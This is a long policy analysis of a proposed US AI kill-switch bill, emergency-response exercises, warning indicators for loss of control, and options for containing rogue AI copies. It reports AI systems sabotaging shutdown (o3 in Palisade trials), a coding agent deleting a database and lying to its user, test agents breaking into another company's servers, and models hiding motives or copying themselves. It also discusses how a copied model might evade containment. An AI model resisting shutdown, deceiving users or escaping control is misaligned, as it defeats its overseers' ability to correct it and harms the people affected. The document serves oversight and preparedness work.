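The bill applies to AI systems that took a great deal of computing power to develop, enough to cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it meets three conditions:

- it operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one;
- it offers the system to others, for example as a hosted service;
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

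Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The definition would almost certainly not cover the Ohio software company in the water-utility attack, which is only a customer, but it might well cover the developer whose model the company uses.

The bill's revenue condition can be read in two ways. If a company must meet it separately for each model, the bill can't cover a model in the year it is released, because the model earned nothing the year before. Anthropic released Fable in June 2026, so under this reading the bill would not have applied to Fable until 2027. Under the other reading, one product with enough revenue would bring the company and all its large models under the bill, including unreleased ones. CISA could clarify this, since it would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

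By the same 90-day deadline, CISA would have to write rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. CISA's voluntary standards on how to do this would not be due for 180 days, so companies might have to build these controls before they see the standards.

### What counts as an incident

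The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

1. The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. The model does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. The model hides a capability, intention or action from a system that monitors it or can shut it down.
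4. The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing its own safety restrictions, and getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the second kind requires harm. The fourth is very broad. *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (Lieu, 2026) describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April while trying to fix a problem with login credentials. If the agent ran on a covered model, the deletion could count as a loss-of-control scenario, though most people would call it a bad software accident.

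The fourth category is so broad that the requirement that an incident has already occurred is less strict than it sounds. An agent that breaks into the water utility's control system against its operator's instructions has already caused an incident, so the Secretary would not have to wait until someone was harmed.

But evidence that a model could do harm would not be enough. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the sponsors' announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, blurs this by describing a power over any system "that can cause catastrophic harm" and citing the June action against Fable as one of two cases whose problems the bill addresses. Commerce acted against Fable because of what people might do with it. No publicly known event at the time clearly fits any of the four categories, so the Secretary probably could not have used the bill's emergency power.

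CISA's rules might deal with risk a little earlier. The bill directs CISA to consider a graduated framework that applies when there is "a credible risk" of an incident. The steps range from slowing a model down, to disabling one of its capabilities, to moving its users to an earlier version. However, the rules would only require companies to be able to take these steps. The Secretary still could not order them to do so until an incident had occurred.

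### From the order to the appeal

The Secretary would act through CISA's director after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom could veto the order. The bill doesn't require anyone to consult the FBI, although the FBI leads investigations of cyber incidents under the 2016 directive and might have good reasons to want a system left running longer.

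The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. "As soon as practicable", the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of what the system did), warn operators and users where it can, and confirm that it has obeyed the order. CISA then verifies compliance through an audit, inspection or other technical review, and the Secretary reports to Congress.

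Suppose an order arrives at noon on a Monday. The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey in the meantime. If it asks on Wednesday, the Secretary has until the following Monday to decide, and if the Secretary doesn't answer by then, the request is denied. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule and no expiry date for the order. A mistaken order could therefore keep a commercial model offline for a week before anyone outside the executive branch had ruled on it, unless the court paused it sooner.

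A company that broke the ordinary rules would face fines of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher maximum, 25 days of fines would total $500 million, the yearly revenue that brings a company under the bill. But the Secretary could impose a fine only after reasonable notice and a chance for a hearing, so a lawsuit would probably be quicker if a company refused to switch off a dangerous model. The Secretary could ask the Attorney General to sue as soon as a violation seemed imminent, and a judge could order the company to comply.

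### A model on its developer's own servers

The bill would work best here, because the developer can obey within hours, as Anthropic did in June.

It would also allow a much narrower response than the export-control letter did. In the Ohio case, the Secretary could order the developer to suspend the Ohio company's account without interrupting service for anyone else. The developer would probably do that anyway if officials called and asked. A legal order would matter if the developer doubted the government's evidence, or if the agent belonged to a customer it didn't want to lose.

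The version with a foreign state behind the account is harder to classify, because the agent is doing what its operator wants. The developer never intended it to attack a water utility, but the bill refers to what the "developer or operator" intended. If an attack counts as intended whenever the operator wanted it, this one fits neither the second nor the fourth category, however many people it kills. If an attack counts as unintended whenever the developer did not want it, almost any serious misuse of a model could count as a loss of control, and the Secretary would have power over ordinary crimes committed with AI. Congress could resolve the ambiguity by changing a few words, but it would first have to decide whether the law should cover only rogue systems or any dangerous system.

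### An incident that begins in a test

All four categories exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The July break-in began during such a test.

A government lawyer could still argue that OpenAI's test did not count as red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and OpenAI no longer controlled the environment once its agents were inside Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could reply that it was conducting "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. It could add that the main model was never on sale. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others, which would exclude that model regardless of how the test was classified.

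An exception for testing is sensible because testers try to make a model misbehave, and a developer that risked a shutdown order every time they succeeded would have a reason to test less. However, the exception also removes much of the early warning that tests provide. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute argued for the bill on the grounds that advanced models in controlled tests had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers, but under the bill, none of those results could trigger an order or even a report.

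A narrower exception could cover only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. Developers could still provoke their models in private tests, but a break-in at another company would not be exempt. Even with this change, a shutdown order in July would have come too late to prevent the intrusion, because OpenAI learned of it only after it was over. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it.

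### A stolen copy on a stranger's rented servers

It is hard to say who should receive a shutdown order if someone steals a model's weights, or the model copies itself, and the copy runs on machines that a stranger has rented with a stolen card.

The stranger operates the model but has not earned $500 million from it. The cloud provider owns the machines, but renting out a virtual machine is not the same as offering the model running inside it. Some cloud providers sell access to large models and could be covered entities for that business, but the coverage would not clearly extend to models that customers run on rented machines. The original developer is covered but has no access to the copy.

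If the model had copied itself outside a test, that would at least count as a covered incident, since the bill's list includes a model's unauthorised access to its own weights. The Secretary could then order the developer to act. The bill's list of possible measures is open-ended, so the order might require the developer to help identify the copy or share details of how the model behaves. That could help the FBI, but the government would still need the cloud provider's cooperation or a seizure warrant to stop the copy.

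Open-weight models raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, as Rep. Ted Lieu accepts. In a CNBC interview that his office reproduced as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he said that the bill as written would not affect these models, though he did not rule out adding them to "the alert system" later. He pointed out that once a company has released such a model, people can change it however they like and the company can't fix it.

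There is also a technical objection. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that a clever model may respond to the possibility of shutdown by hiding its motives, disabling the switch or copying itself elsewhere. Developers have already caught models trying all three. The bill treats each of these as an incident, which gives the Secretary grounds to act, but only if somebody notices.

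### Arguments over the bill

Lieu argues mainly for preparation. He wrote that in June the government had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies", and that it had no defined thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He compares the new power to the government's existing power to order recalls of contaminated food and defective cars. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, adds that no law currently guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their own systems.

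The point about preparation is persuasive, given the legal doubts about the export-control letter. Lieu also cites polling in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. The polling is less helpful, because the dispute is mostly about who may use the switch and when. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) found lawmakers' proposals dangerously unclear on both questions.

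Some conservatives see the bill as a power grab. The headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles 2026) warns that the government could shut down AI technology "on a whim". That is an exaggeration, since the Secretary must identify an incident, consult two other officials, keep the response proportionate and tell Congress. Commerce needed much less than that in June. The worry has some basis, though. The fourth kind of incident is broad enough to cover many ordinary malfunctions, the Secretary alone decides whether an incident has occurred, and the company must obey before it can contest the order. Outsiders might also struggle to check the decision, because the bill exempts the company's nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information requests.

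Lieu replies that the government would "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The draft requires a proportionate response, but it doesn't require the Secretary to try a milder measure first or explain why one would fail.

CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that a mandatory kill switch would be the same kind of deliberate weakness as the Clipper Chip, and that attackers would look for it. The Clipper Chip was an encryption chip that the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in government access, and researchers found a serious flaw in it the next year. The article also predicts that foreign governments will avoid American agents that Washington can turn off, and argues that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous an agent is.

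The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weak for hosted models because the bill gives the government no key or remote control. The company keeps control of the switch, and any developer that runs its own servers already has one. The worry about foreign customers is harder to answer, especially after customers around the world lost access to Fable overnight in June.

Banks, utilities and other businesses are building these models into their operations, so a shutdown could itself cause damage. A hospital whose software relied on a model might learn of the order only when the software stopped working. When CISA writes its rules, the bill requires it to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and measures such as backup systems, but the clause on emergency orders doesn't repeat the requirement to consider that risk. The Secretary would presumably weigh the harm when judging whether an order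 is proportionate, but it would be safer for the bill to require this explicitly.

The sponsors promise in their announcement to preserve forensic records "so we actually learn from failures". The duty to keep weights and telemetry would help investigators establish which model was involved and what it did. But this duty begins only with the order, so it wouldn't protect anything a company deletes earlier. It also falls on the developer, so it wouldn't protect evidence on a customer's rented machine, and it doesn't explicitly cover working memory.

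Lieu rejected the complaint that the bill would slow innovation. He said on CNBC that it leaves companies free to build models as they like and applies only once a finished model turns out to have a catastrophic flaw, and he compared it to crash tests for cars. That fits the bill's text fairly well, but it also means the bill would do little about models still in the laboratory, where the trouble started in July.

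### The bill's prospects and its rivals

By late November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, without a vote. It had 12 cosponsors by 19 October, ten Democrats and two Republicans. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress takes over in January, when unfinished bills lapse. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, so he would be in a better position to promote it next year.

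The Senate is a bigger obstacle. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that its sources considered a planned bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune the only viable option before 2027. Days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stops states from setting stricter rules than the federal government's.

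The Senate also blocked Republican Senator John Kennedy's attempt to speed up his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would require an emergency shutdown mechanism in advanced models sold in the United States but let companies decide when to use it, according to Mark (2026) in *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*. This avoids the complaint about government power, but the bill would not help if a company refused to act or, like OpenAI in July, didn't know that its agents had got out.

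Moran's earlier AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in late June, would force developers to disclose safety incidents involving their models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Officials can't order a shutdown unless they know about a problem, so the reporting bill may be more useful in practice than the AI Kill Switch Act.

Three broader proposals would give the power to the Commerce Department. Each would create a regulator there, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) by the news site Transformer.

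| Proposal | Relevant power | How it might have applied in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | The government could block a dangerous model, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards | Officials would first have had to know about the research model |
| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Approval for release would not have come up, because OpenAI never meant to release the main model |
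| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and officials could also limit how fast capabilities grow | Evaluators at OpenAI might have heard about the alarms of 27 June and 5 July |

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the original bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since outlined the revision, which would let states keep stronger protections.

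A power to block a model is most useful before the model is widely used, when nobody depends on it yet. It could prevent some of the emergencies that the Kill Switch Act is meant to end. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering the period when a model exists only inside a laboratory, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, while the Kill Switch Act's emergency power has no waiting period.

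### Ordering the building to shut down

All these American proposals work mainly through the company that develops or offers the model. A British amendment on the emergency shutdown of data centres instead addresses their operators. This would give officials someone to contact about a stolen copy running on machines rented by an unknown customer. If they knew where the machines were, they would not have to establish who made the model, who owned the account or whether anyone had intended the attack.

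Closing a whole building to stop one account would cut off everyone else in it, a drawback shared with section 706 of the Communications Act. The building's operator may also be only a landlord that supplies space, power and cooling to a cloud provider. Such an operator could disconnect a row of equipment but might be unable to tell which virtual machine was attacking the water utility.

The most useful order against the stolen copy would therefore go to the cloud provider and name a particular account or machine. The Kill Switch Act lists suspending an account among its possible measures, but Congress would need to extend the emergency power to companies that rent out computing power, whether or not they sell the model.

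## RAND's simulated White House response to an attack by AI agents

Officials would have to know that an AI system was causing the trouble before they could order a shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act. In spring 2025 the research organisation RAND began asking current and former officials what they would do before they knew the cause. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which a cyberattack kills people in Los Angeles and the attackers turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls. All four runs took place before the Claude espionage campaign and the Hugging Face break-in, so the players had no real case of this kind to draw on.

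### How the exercise worked

The players played members of the Principals Committee, the group of cabinet secretaries and other senior officials on the National Security Council who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator acted as the national security adviser and chaired the meeting. Each two-hour run had two turns. In each turn, an expert briefed the players, who then discussed what to recommend.

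The first turn is set in late 2025 or early 2026. An attack on computer-controlled machines has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. It hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. US intelligence reports similar attacks worldwide, and the players are not told who is responsible. The attack would probably rank at the top of the official severity scale.

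The second turn takes place a week later. The government has confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack by themselves. The agents have since spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what their goals are.

Each run had different players. Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former government officials, seven of whom had held top posts. The rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. The fourth group had only current and former officials, while the third had one official and 11 analysts.

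RAND invited people from the Pentagon, the State, Treasury and Commerce departments, and the intelligence agencies. It doesn't list Justice or Homeland Security, which lead the response to a cyber incident under the 2016 directive, although FBI staff could have come as part of the intelligence community. The two departments' apparent absence may be why the report covers military and diplomatic options but not warrants or seizures.

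### Who the players thought was responsible

All four groups argued about who was behind the attack, because the answer changed almost everything else they wanted to do.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member of the coalition |
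| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks worldwide before the agent spreads further | Essential partner |

The worst mistake would probably be to blame the wrong attacker in the first week. A committee that blamed China could spend that week moving forces towards Taiwan, then learn that it needed China's help to clean up the internet. The United States could hardly ask for that help while mobilising against China. Fear of further attacks also made the players more willing to take aggressive and disruptive steps, so they would be under pressure to choose a response before they knew who was responsible.

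The exercise's one-week timeline for attributing a worldwide attack looks optimistic. In July 2026, four days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and the discovery that OpenAI's agents were responsible, in a case where nobody had died and both companies were American and willing to compare evidence.

The players identified some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, which RAND calls "no-regret" responses. These were to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Officials therefore need to know who is responsible before they retaliate or choose their allies, but this matters much less for containing the attack.

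There is a similar distinction in law. Cyber Command's explicit permission to disrupt Chinese attacks applies only when an attack has been attributed to China, while the FBI's 2021 warrant to remove web shells did not require attribution. But isolating a private data centre, even as a no-regret step, might depend on the company's cooperation.

### After the players learned that AI agents were responsible

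In the second turn, all four groups wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far.

All four groups also wanted to work with other governments, including China's, and said a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI should exist before a crisis. A Chinese national standards committee issued an emergency-response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), which would give American officials something concrete to discuss. The players also worried that China or another state would take advantage of the crisis, and they wanted ways to deter that.

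Every group wanted to shut down infected machines without shutting down everything. The players didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, so they relied on Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. Private companies own most such machines, and many robots come from abroad. Some players wanted physical shutdown switches built into the machines, since a compromised robot might ignore a command sent over the network.

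Only two groups discussed what to tell the public, and they could not agree on what civilians should do. Some players wanted people to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that the committee would need to coordinate a response.

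Smith and colleagues don't report what each group finally recommended to the president, or how many players favoured each option, so readers can't use the exercise to predict whether a real committee would strike China, or how soon. It also can't show how likely such an attack is, because RAND wrote the agents' spread into the scenario and deliberately emphasised loss of control. The organisers prepared the options the players discussed and made small changes between runs, and the players faced no real consequences for a bad decision.

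The exercise is better evidence of what officials would lack. A group of officials and a separate group of mostly junior analysts asked for much the same things: quick attribution, a way to shut down particular systems, and a plan written beforehand. Smith and colleagues plan to rerun the scenario with some of these in place, which would be a fairer test of whether they help.

### Detection, escalation and containment

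Three months earlier, RAND had published a more systematic study of the problem, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). It divides the response into detecting a loss of control, escalating it to people who can act, and containing the system, and finds serious gaps at each stage.

**Detection.** Governments and companies have not agreed on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs are. Detection depends mostly on developers, who test their models before release and monitor them afterwards, with few independent checks. A model may behave differently in a test than in use, and people can modify an open model without anyone monitoring them. Customers may also miss warning signs. Another RAND paper cites a Deloitte survey of companies already adopting AI, in which only one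 in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The Ohio software company in the water-utility case could easily lack such a system.

Developers' published safety frameworks differ on when and how to raise the alarm. No clear threshold exists for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

Firewalls and malware detection are essential for containing a rogue AI system but may not be enough, and containment could fail if the system gains control of large resources before anyone notices.

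OpenAI's trouble in the summer of 2026 fits the middle stage best, because staff received an alarm in June and let the test continue, which a better detector would not have fixed. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write down their escalation procedures and practise them regularly. They also want governments to consider mandatory incident reports, protect whistleblowers and share more information, including on who is using large amounts of computing power. Tracking this could help officials find a stolen copy of a model on rented machines.

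Most research is still about preventing such an event. Gruetzemacher found very little work on what to do once a system is operating outside human control.

### An intelligence method for spotting loss of control

In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly try to supply the missing thresholds by adapting "indications and warning", a method that American intelligence analysts developed during the Cold War to anticipate attacks. The three work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and Kelly previously worked for the FBI and the National Security Council.

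Analysts using the method first list what to look for. For a missile attack, the list might include troop movements and build-ups of equipment. Each item is an indicator, and evidence that it is happening is an indication. Enough indications can trigger a response that officials planned beforehand.

The paper proposes seven indicators for AI:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate;
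- manipulating people;
- deceiving people;
- resisting shutdown or correction;
- acquiring resources without permission;
- pursuing a goal that looked right in training but turns out to be wrong in new situations;
- drifting away from safe behaviour over time.

It then sets out six warning levels.

| Level | Name | What analysts have seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | No indications anywhere |
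| 1 | Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium | Isolated incidents in everyday use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | High | Incidents with a consistent pattern across different deployments, or two or more indicators in one system |
| 4 | Severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
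| 5 | Emergency | Controls have failed, corrective measures don't work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

These levels have the same names as those on the government's severity scale for cyber incidents, but they depend on how a system behaves as well as on the harm it causes. An escaped model that had only sent spam could therefore rank much higher on this scale than on the government's.

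### How an analyst would use the indicators

An analyst checking for unauthorised resource acquisition would look for unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permissions and data leaving the system. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. This is a clear indication of such acquisition, but it is level 1 because it happened inside a company's research systems.

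Six days later the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's computers. An analyst could now argue for level 2, because the agents had left the laboratory and affected a working business. By October, Anthropic, Google and Meta had reported similar escapes. The analyst could then reasonably move to level 3, because the pattern was consistent across several developers. All these models were still being tested, which could count against that rating, but the tests were no longer controlled and the agents had broken into real companies.

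Resistance to shutdown is harder to judge from outside. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 laboratory trials run by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour. Clearer instructions reduced such sabotage but did not eliminate it in every model. These results support level 1.

Suppose the cloud provider closes the ownerless account in the water-utility attack, and two hours later the same attack resumes from a new account with another stolen card. This could be an AI system resisting shutdown, but a human criminal would do the same. To tell the difference, the analyst would need the agent's instructions and logs, from the developer or from a machine whose memory the provider had saved. The indicators are therefore much more useful to a company watching its own agents than to outsiders trying to establish whether an AI system is behind an attack, which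 is what RAND's players most wanted to know.

In 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told the customer that the deletion could not be undone. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see three indicators in this case: deception, self-preservation and scheming. The agent also concealed what it had done and caused measurable harm. The paper doesn't specify whether an incident must meet all the criteria for level 4, a "severe" loss of control, or just one. This incident would qualify if one is enough, but not if all are required, because it was not widespread. The paper describes it as isolated and quickly contained.

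### Too late or too often

A fixed threshold can easily prompt action too early or too late. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concede that by level 4 the dangerous systems may already be in wide use. AI systems also act faster than people can respond, and a future system might lose control in a way no indicator describes. RAND also found that models may behave differently in tests, so the early indications at level 1 might never appear.

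A threshold low enough to avoid this would trigger constant warnings. If the Replit accident counts as severe, officials would soon receive warnings about ordinary software failures and learn to ignore them. Acting on a false alarm also does harm, as it did when Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable in June 2026.

The best reply is to attach different actions to different levels of warning, so that a weak warning triggers only a reversible action that causes little disruption. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that finds technology for American intelligence agencies, recommends a version of this. Its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) notes that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. It recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use, with guidance on what to do with the system while the cause is being investigated, when to keep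 watching it and when to intervene.

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA partly addresses the complaint about speed. It recommends that developers decide in advance how to respond to defined scenarios and build systems that enforce those responses automatically. For example, a company could cut an agent's network connection as soon as the agent tried to copy model weights, and let staff decide afterwards whether to restore it. If the alarm was false, the company would lose a few hours of work.

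This works well for a developer, which sees the warning first and can act on its own machines. The government, by contrast, often learns of an incident late, and the steps it can clearly take on its own authority tend to be drastic, so officials have good reason to wait for stronger evidence. CEPA's proposed thresholds for narrow, reversible steps would let cloud providers act while they wait.

### Federal plans in 2025 and 2026

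In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for AI security incidents that describes how companies can voluntarily share information and what the agency will do with it (CISA, 2025). CISA refined the playbook through two tabletop exercises with industry, hosted by Microsoft and the AI company Scale AI. The playbook's working definition of an incident, which Raunak and Cihon quote, concerns threats to the security of an AI system or the systems connected to it. This definition fits someone stealing or tampering with a model much better than a model attacking a water utility.

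The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further, calling for AI to be added to existing incident response plans to minimize disruption to essential services if an AI system failed. It told NIST to work with industry on standards, response frameworks and technical equipment, including "fly-away kits", the portable gear that response teams take to a victim's site. CNAS (2025) called the plan ambitious but found that it didn't specify how agencies would carry it out or under what authority.

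Ten months later NIST held a workshop on the subject. Its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), reports more than 400 participants. The agenda included a panel on who is responsible for what when AI agents are involved. One of the panel's speakers was from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into two months later. The agenda also listed speakers from Amazon, Google and CrowdStrike, but none from the FBI, CISA or the military.

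The workshop led to a report, also published in November. The workshop, its report and October's voluntary guidance are the main public results of the Action Plan's request so far. They give companies useful advice, but they don't settle which official would decide to act against a rogue system, or on what evidence. NIST still has to update its main guide to responding to cyber incidents and clarify how responsibility should be divided among developers, businesses that deploy AI, and users.

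CISA has also told its staff what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the guidance borrows its terms from military and intelligence planning. The guidance resembles the warning method, but it concerns cyber and infrastructure threats in general. The government doesn't appear to have published results from any exercise of its own on a rogue AI system, though it may have held secret ones.

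AI companies are rehearsing too, but partly for a public revolt. According to Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have been planning for a revolt after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. They are focusing mainly on educating members of Congress, and hope to shape the laws Congress passes after such an event. OpenAI told Curi that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it doesn't regard them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

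Any federal warning system would also need reports from victims. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule implementing the 2022 reporting law for critical infrastructure was still awaiting White House review in November 2026. CISA has meanwhile added more technical detail to its reporting form, but until the rule takes effect, the law does not require the water utility to fill it in.

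## A system copied across many clouds and countries

Shutdown orders and containment plans are mostly designed to stop a single system. A model that obtained its own weights could run many copies of itself at once, on machines rented or hijacked from several companies in several countries. No publicly known AI system has done this.

Suppose the cloud provider closes the ownerless account in the water-utility attack, and investigators then find 60 more copies of the same model:

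- 25 run in the United States, on servers belonging to two American providers.
- 15 run in Germany, in a data centre that belongs to one of those two providers.
- 12 run on the servers of a Dutch hosting company.
- 8 run in a country whose government does not answer American requests.

The two American providers could suspend the first 40 copies within hours. They control their machines in Germany as fully as those in Virginia, so no US official would need to access a computer in Germany. The Dutch company could suspend its copies if someone persuaded it to, and Dutch police could seek a court order if it refused. Nobody willing to help can reach the other eight copies. If those eight can rent new machines while officials negotiate, there may soon be 60 copies again, so the shutdowns would have to happen at nearly the same time.

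### What the copies would need

A system like this would need computing power, money, accounts and network connections, and companies control access to all of them.

| Need | Who could cut it off | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Cloud providers can suspend accounts, and data-centre operators can cut the electricity | Somebody must first work out which machines to stop |
| Money | Banks, card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges can freeze accounts | Hijacked machines cost the system nothing |
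| Accounts | Providers can check new customers, and owners can cancel stolen passwords and keys | Checks vary between companies and countries |
| Network connections | Internet providers can isolate a machine or discard its traffic | The copy is still there when the connection returns |

The system's computing power is probably the best target. The first models capable of running a long hacking campaign alone would probably need tens to hundreds of high-end AI chips. These chips are mostly in data centres, so agencies would have far fewer places to search than with an ordinary botnet. This advantage is shrinking, because the computing power needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of two or three a year.

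Renting chips also takes a steady income. A copy that can't pay its bill loses its machine, and an early rogue system might run out of money. AI agents tested in 2025 could set up rented machines but failed cloud companies' identity checks. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so that result is weak evidence about what they can do now.

On a weak suspicion, a provider could suspend an account's credentials or slow down the chips it uses. With strong evidence of serious danger, the data center's operator could cut power to the equipment by hand, which would work even if the AI system had interfered with the provider's software.

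But evidence might be hard to assemble. Anthropic was able to watch the 2025 espionage campaign on its own service. Each company hosting some of the 60 copies would see only its own customers, and might notice just a few accounts using more computing power than usual. Someone would have to compare the companies' records. The joint team under the 2016 directive could do this for American companies, but a Dutch or Singaporean company would have no duty to take part.

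Officials might also have to settle for limiting the system rather than eradicating it. Police have never eliminated cybercrime, but they make it riskier and more expensive. Steadily disrupting a rogue system's accounts and payments could similarly keep it small, as long as its copies didn't improve faster than the defenders or find a government willing to shelter them.

### Nuclear explosions in space

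If copies had spread too far for this, the government might consider measures that affect the whole world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three. It assumes that a rogue AI is already worldwide, or soon will be, and that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic risk to humanity and to the survival of the US government. That is a far greater threat than eight copies attacking a water utility.

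Vermeer chose options that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and set aside missile strikes and microwave weapons because they would be hard to use globally. His pessimistic findings therefore apply to last resorts, and don't show that a smaller outbreak would be impossible to contain.

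The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead explodes in space, and the pulse creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At full strength, it could put 500 volts across a conductor one centimetre long, enough to destroy many small components. The aim would be to wreck the computers running the AI or the power grid that supplies them.

Nobody knows how much equipment would fail in an electromagnetic pulse, and the only real test would be to set one off. A windowless, metal-sided building cuts the strength of the pulse inside to about a tenth, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. Power lines are more exposed because long wires pick up more energy. The pulse could therefore black out nearby hospitals without damaging the AI's chips.

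The number of warheads needed is also a problem. One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse is close to full strength over only about 100,000 of them. Vermeer estimated that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The atmosphere would have to recover between explosions, which might give the AI time to react.

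Other nuclear powers would see what looked like the start of a nuclear war and might fire back. Even if they didn't, people would have lost much of the electricity and communications they needed to fight whatever remained of the AI. Vermeer concluded that an electromagnetic pulse may not be a viable option, and that cutting power to a region would be better wherever officials knew which machines to target.

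### Closing the internet

In theory, shutting down the internet would stop copies from spreading and coordinating with one another. Vermeer considered three ways to do it.

One way to cut off a system copied this widely would be to disrupt internet routing. The internet consists of many separately run networks, which constantly announce to neighbouring networks which addresses they can reach. If the large companies that run its backbone all withdrew these announcements together, most of the internet would become unreachable. The US government would need control of nearly all these companies at the same moment, and many are outside the United States. Other networks' monitoring systems would also detect the withdrawals and might automatically reverse them.

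Another option targets the domain name system, which turns a web address into the number that computers use to find the site. At the top of the system are 13 root servers, which 12 organisations run through nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, including three that are part of the federal government, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. The US government could therefore close the domain name system more easily than the routing system. However, most lookups would fail only after about a day, because many computers store recent addresses.

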